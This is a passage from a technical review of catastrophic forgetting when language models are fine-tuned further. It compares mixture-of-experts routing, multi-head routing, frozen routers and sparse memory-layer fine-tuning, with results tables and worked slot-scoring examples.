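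Replay had a much larger effect. It cut forgetting by about 70% in all three models but reduced the gain on new data by about 6%. The dense model with replay forgot a third as much as either sparse model without it. By comparison, the MoE model forgot 17% less than the dense model.

Even that 17% may not come entirely from sparsity, because the MoE model stores more than twice as many weights as the dense model, and the dense model had pretrained on twice as much text. Each result comes from a single run. NESTOR forgot less than the MoE model in all eight comparisons, but the average difference without replay was only 0.007.

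### Why sparse attention added so little

Different tokens use many of the same columns in NESTOR. Each token uses three of the eight columns in the first block of layers and all eight in the last. From the third block onwards, each token uses at least five columns, so any two tokens must share at least two. The columns also share some experts. This overlap may be why NESTOR's advantage over the MoE model was so small.

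Chu and colleagues theoretically analyze a simpler case in which each token uses only one column. Training on one kind of data then leaves the columns for other kinds unchanged, so the model forgets nothing about them. In the corresponding MoE model, all forgetting of other kinds of data comes from one shared attention matrix, which determines what information attention passes on. Forgetting is worse when the old and new data rely on overlapping directions in that matrix.

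Freezing the shared matrix would prevent this forgetting without reducing what the simplified MoE model can represent. But the analysis assumes that both models are given each input's data type, so it doesn't cover routing mistakes. It also assumes that the models already give the best possible answers on the old data at the start.

### A bottleneck before the router

Attention can also cause forgetting through the information it gives the router. Attention has several heads, each with its own weights, which can pick up different features of the text. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that combining the heads' outputs into one vector makes it hard for the router to separate these features, so the router sends tokens with quite different combinations of features to the same expert.

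They described each token by four features: the text's subject area, the opinion it expresses, how common the token is and where it appears. They then measured how many combinations of these features each expert handles:

N_eff = 1 / (sum of the squared shares of each combination)

If an expert handles four combinations equally often, N_eff is 4. If one combination accounts for 70% of the expert's tokens and the other three for 10% each, N_eff is about 1.9. Experts with a higher N_eff had larger increases in loss on old data after further training.

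Chen and colleagues explain this by the gradients from different combinations, which were close to perpendicular, so no single update could suit them all. This is incomplete, because perpendicular steps do no harm to first order. Harm can still build up over many steps, as Zheng and colleagues' bound allows, but Chen and colleagues assume in their theorem, rather than show, that an update is likely enough to hurt most of the combinations.

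Their remedy, MH-MoE, cuts the vector into slices and gives each slice its own router and experts. With eight slices and a choice of one expert out of four for each, a token can take 4⁸ = 65,536 routes. They tested it by training two sizes of the Qwen3 language model on eight tasks in sequence. The table shows the average fall in score on each task after the model learned it, in points:

| Method | 0.6 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
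|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter for all tasks | 19.0 | 7.3 |
| LoRA with elastic weight consolidation | 12.3 | 7.5 |
| LoRA with perpendicular updates | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Standard MoE | 11.2 | 5.5 |
| MH-MoE | 4.5 | 5.1 |

In the smaller model, MH-MoE removed more than half of the standard MoE's forgetting. The standard version had only four experts per layer, so the researchers also tried one with 26 experts that used five at a time. It had about as many possible routes as MH-MoE and the same total number of weights, but still lost 9.3 points, so spare capacity doesn't explain the improvement. But in the larger model, MH-MoE's advantage almost disappeared.

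In these experiments, the original dense model stayed frozen, including its attention weights, and training changed only the routers and the experts, which were small LoRA adapters added to the model. The results therefore concern routing based on mixed features, whereas in Chu and colleagues' analysis, forgetting occurs because training changes the shared matrix. It is also unclear how closely each slice matches one attention head, because a standard transformer mixes the heads' outputs before passing them on.

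### Should the router keep learning?

A router that keeps training may start sending old inputs to the wrong experts. In *SAME*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in a model for images and text that learned eight tasks in sequence. After each task, they ran the first task's test examples through the model again. The router's choices moved further and further from its original ones.

To test whether this explained all the forgetting, they froze the experts saved after each task and retrained only the router on the first task. Accuracy still didn't return to its original level, and it fell especially sharply after the second and fifth tasks. So the experts themselves had lost some of what they had learned, and freezing the router alone would not have prevented that loss. Hou, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *PASs-MoE* that training the router and experts together makes forgetting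 worse, because the routing and the experts' abilities drift together away from their early specialisation.

Xie and colleagues limit the experts' drift by estimating how much an update ΔW would change an expert's output on old inputs:

average of ‖ΔW x‖² = trace(ΔW C ΔWᵀ)

C is the average of xxᵀ over a layer's old inputs. Like gradient projection memory, this method keeps a summary of those inputs instead of the examples themselves.

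*Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) makes the theoretical case for stopping the router's training. In its model, each round brings a linear regression task from a fixed pool. The router adds a little random noise to each expert's score and sends the task to the expert with the highest total, and only that expert learns. The router's training favours experts that need little change to fit the task, and also balances the number of tasks each expert receives.

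When there are more experts than tasks, each expert eventually specialises in one task and stops changing. From then on, only the balancing part of the loss still trains the router, and this gradually evens out the scores. Li and colleagues express the sizes involved as powers of σ₀, a number below 1 that measures how much the tasks differ. If σ₀ = 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, they are:

| | Size |
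|---|---|
| Score gap between experts for different tasks, once they have specialised | 0.03 |
| Random noise added to the scores | 0.003 |
| Score gap between any two experts, if the router keeps training | 0.0003 |

At first, the gap between experts for different tasks is ten times the noise, so the router reliably picks a suitable one. If training continues, the noise becomes ten times the gap and the choice is close to random. Experts then receive the wrong tasks and start to forget.

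If the router stops updating in time, learning new tasks causes no further forgetting. In simulations with six tasks and 2,000 rounds, errors fell almost to zero when the router stopped updating, but swung widely when it continued. Using more experts than necessary only delayed specialisation. Li and colleagues saw similar effects in deeper networks trained on photographs.

The theory assumes that the same tasks keep coming back, so the router has been trained on all of them before it stops learning. Fine-tuning often introduces a kind of text that the router has not learned to separate. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) argues that freezing the router severely limits how well the experts can adapt, and recommends a temporary penalty on changes in the router's scores instead. Chu and colleagues' results don't show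 this limitation, since their sparse models with frozen routers learned the new domains about as well as the dense model did.

A frozen router can still send old tokens to different experts, however, because its scores depend on the token vectors it receives, and these change as attention and the lower experts train. Chu and colleagues note that this can happen in their own set-up.

### Memory layers

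A memory layer resembles an MoE layer with a huge number of tiny experts. It contains a table of slots, each with a trainable key vector and a trainable value vector. The layer turns each token's vector into a query, finds the k slots whose keys match it best, and computes a weighted sum of their values. A gating step then scales the result.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin et al., 2025) puts one such layer in the middle of a language model with 1.3 billion weights. The layer has a million slots, and each token reads at most 128 of them. With random selection, the average leak, k/m, would be about 0.013%, compared with 12.5% for a layer that uses 3 of 24 experts.

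Sparse memory fine-tuning freezes the whole model except for the values in a few selected slots. This restores the guarantee that fixed sparse features provide. The keys and the layers below the memory don't change, so each token in an old text still reads the same slots with the same weights. If none of those slots has changed, the model's output on that text stays exactly the same.

The guarantee depends on choosing slots that old text rarely uses. Some slots help with grammar or other general features of language, and nearly every text may read them. To avoid changing these, Lin and colleagues give each slot a TF-IDF score, which search engines use to find words that are characteristic of a document:

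score = (reads of this slot in the batch / all reads in the batch) × ln[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

N is the number of background batches, taken from general text like that used in pretraining, and n is how many of them read the slot at least once. The researchers used 1,000 background batches. Suppose that a new batch makes 1,000 reads, including these:

| Slot | Reads in the new batch | Background batches that read it | Score |
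|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 99 | 0.069 |
| C | 20 | 9 | 0.092 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0.035 |

If a step can change two slots, it changes C and B. Slot A still contributes to the output but stays frozen because every background batch uses it. Choosing by read count alone would have selected A and B, and changing A could have affected almost any text.

The developer has to run some old or general text through the model once to collect the background counts, but doesn't need to train on it again.

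### How well does sparse memory fine-tuning work?

Lin and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact and changing at most 500 slots per step. They then tested it on Natural Questions, a different set of factual questions. Its score fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning, when all three had learned the new facts about equally well. In a second test, the model learned from 1,824 passages taken from Wikipedia articles. LoRA and full fine-tuning learned as much as sparse memory fine-tuning but forgot considerably more.

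In the trivia-facts comparison, each method used the optimiser that worked best for it. Sparse memory fine-tuning used plain gradient descent, and the others used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. AdamW can change weights that the current batch doesn't use. When all the methods used AdamW, sparse memory fine-tuning still forgot less while learning a similar amount, and switching it to plain gradient descent reduced its forgetting further.

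Plain gradient descent helped LoRA and full fine-tuning less than it helped sparse memory fine-tuning. At low learning rates, both stayed at 0.36 on the new facts and 0.14 on Natural Questions, so they apparently learned nothing. At the rates where they learned most, LoRA reached 0.58 and full fine-tuning 0.65 on the new facts, but their scores on Natural Questions fell to 0.09 and 0.01. Sparse memory fine-tuning exceeded 0.7 on the new facts. LoRA's drop on Natural Questions was about 36%, much less than the 71% with AdamW, but it also learned less.

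### Sparse use and sparse updates

A training step can change many slots even when each token uses only a few. A batch of 64 paraphrases with 64 tokens each can make over 500,000 reads. When Lin and colleagues trained every slot that a batch read, the model learned about as much as with sparse memory fine-tuning but forgot more. Training all the weights of the same model caused far more forgetting than either method, although each token read only a few slots in all three cases.

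The choice of slots also affects forgetting. When the researchers selected 500 slots by the number of reads alone, the model learned about as well as with TF-IDF but forgot more. It also forgot more when they took the background counts from the trivia questions instead of general text, because the scores then no longer identified the slots that the old abilities relied on.

Most facts need only a small update. For each fact, the researchers counted the slots shared by all the paraphrases and the test question, and typically found 100 to 500. In two of three examples they describe, changing 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly.

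Chu and colleagues' MoE model is sparse only in its use of experts. Training could change every expert and all the attention weights, and nothing steered the changes away from experts that mattered for web text.

### Adding memory to an existing model

Lin and colleagues built their memory layer into the model before pretraining. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead inserted three memory layers into an already pretrained model, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, and trained them on 50,000 replies from a chat data set. They then fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice questions from medical exams, changing at most 512 of the 16,384 slots in each memory layer per step.

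They tested forgetting with perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, and with trivia questions. They also compared TF-IDF with another way of scoring slots, based on KL divergence:

| Method | Medical exam | Wikipedia perplexity | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Memory added, KL | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Memory added, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 12.8 | 25.5% |
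| Memory in place of feed-forward networks, TF-IDF | 35.5% | 16.5 | 20.7% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

Adding memory preserved the old abilities well, but the model learned much less than with LoRA. It gained 2.5 points on the medical exam with the KL score and almost nothing with TF-IDF, compared with 4.6 points for LoRA. LoRA might also have forgotten less if training had stopped at a 2.5-point gain, so this experiment doesn't show which method forgets less for the same amount of learning. Replacing the original feed-forward networks did substantial damage, even though the updates were just as sparse.

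The design also gives weaker protection than a single memory layer, because changing slots in the lowest memory layer alters the queries in the two above it. The model may then read different slots in those layers when it processes old text. The researchers used AdamW and blocked updates by setting the gradients of unselected slots to zero. Momentum could still have changed those slots unless their code also blocked the rest of the optimiser's update.

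The KL score compares a slot's share of reads in the new batch with its share in background text:

share in batch × ln(share in batch / share in background)

Suppose slot A from the earlier example receives 10% of the reads in the new batch and 2% in the background, while slot C receives 2% and 0.01%. Slot A's KL score is 0.16 and slot C's is 0.11. KL therefore ranks slot A above slot C, even though every background batch uses slot A and its TF-IDF score is zero.

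This may explain why the KL score sometimes increased both learning and forgetting. When training could also adjust the memory's influence on the model, switching from TF-IDF to KL raised medical accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered trivia accuracy by 2.2 points. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the KL score keeps selecting the most heavily read slots, which may also hold factual knowledge.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same team, also got mixed results. It used a slightly different KL score and replaced three of the model's feed-forward networks with memory layers. When the model learned trivia facts, TF-IDF better preserved its score on Natural Questions. When it learned from SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, the KL score made training more stable.
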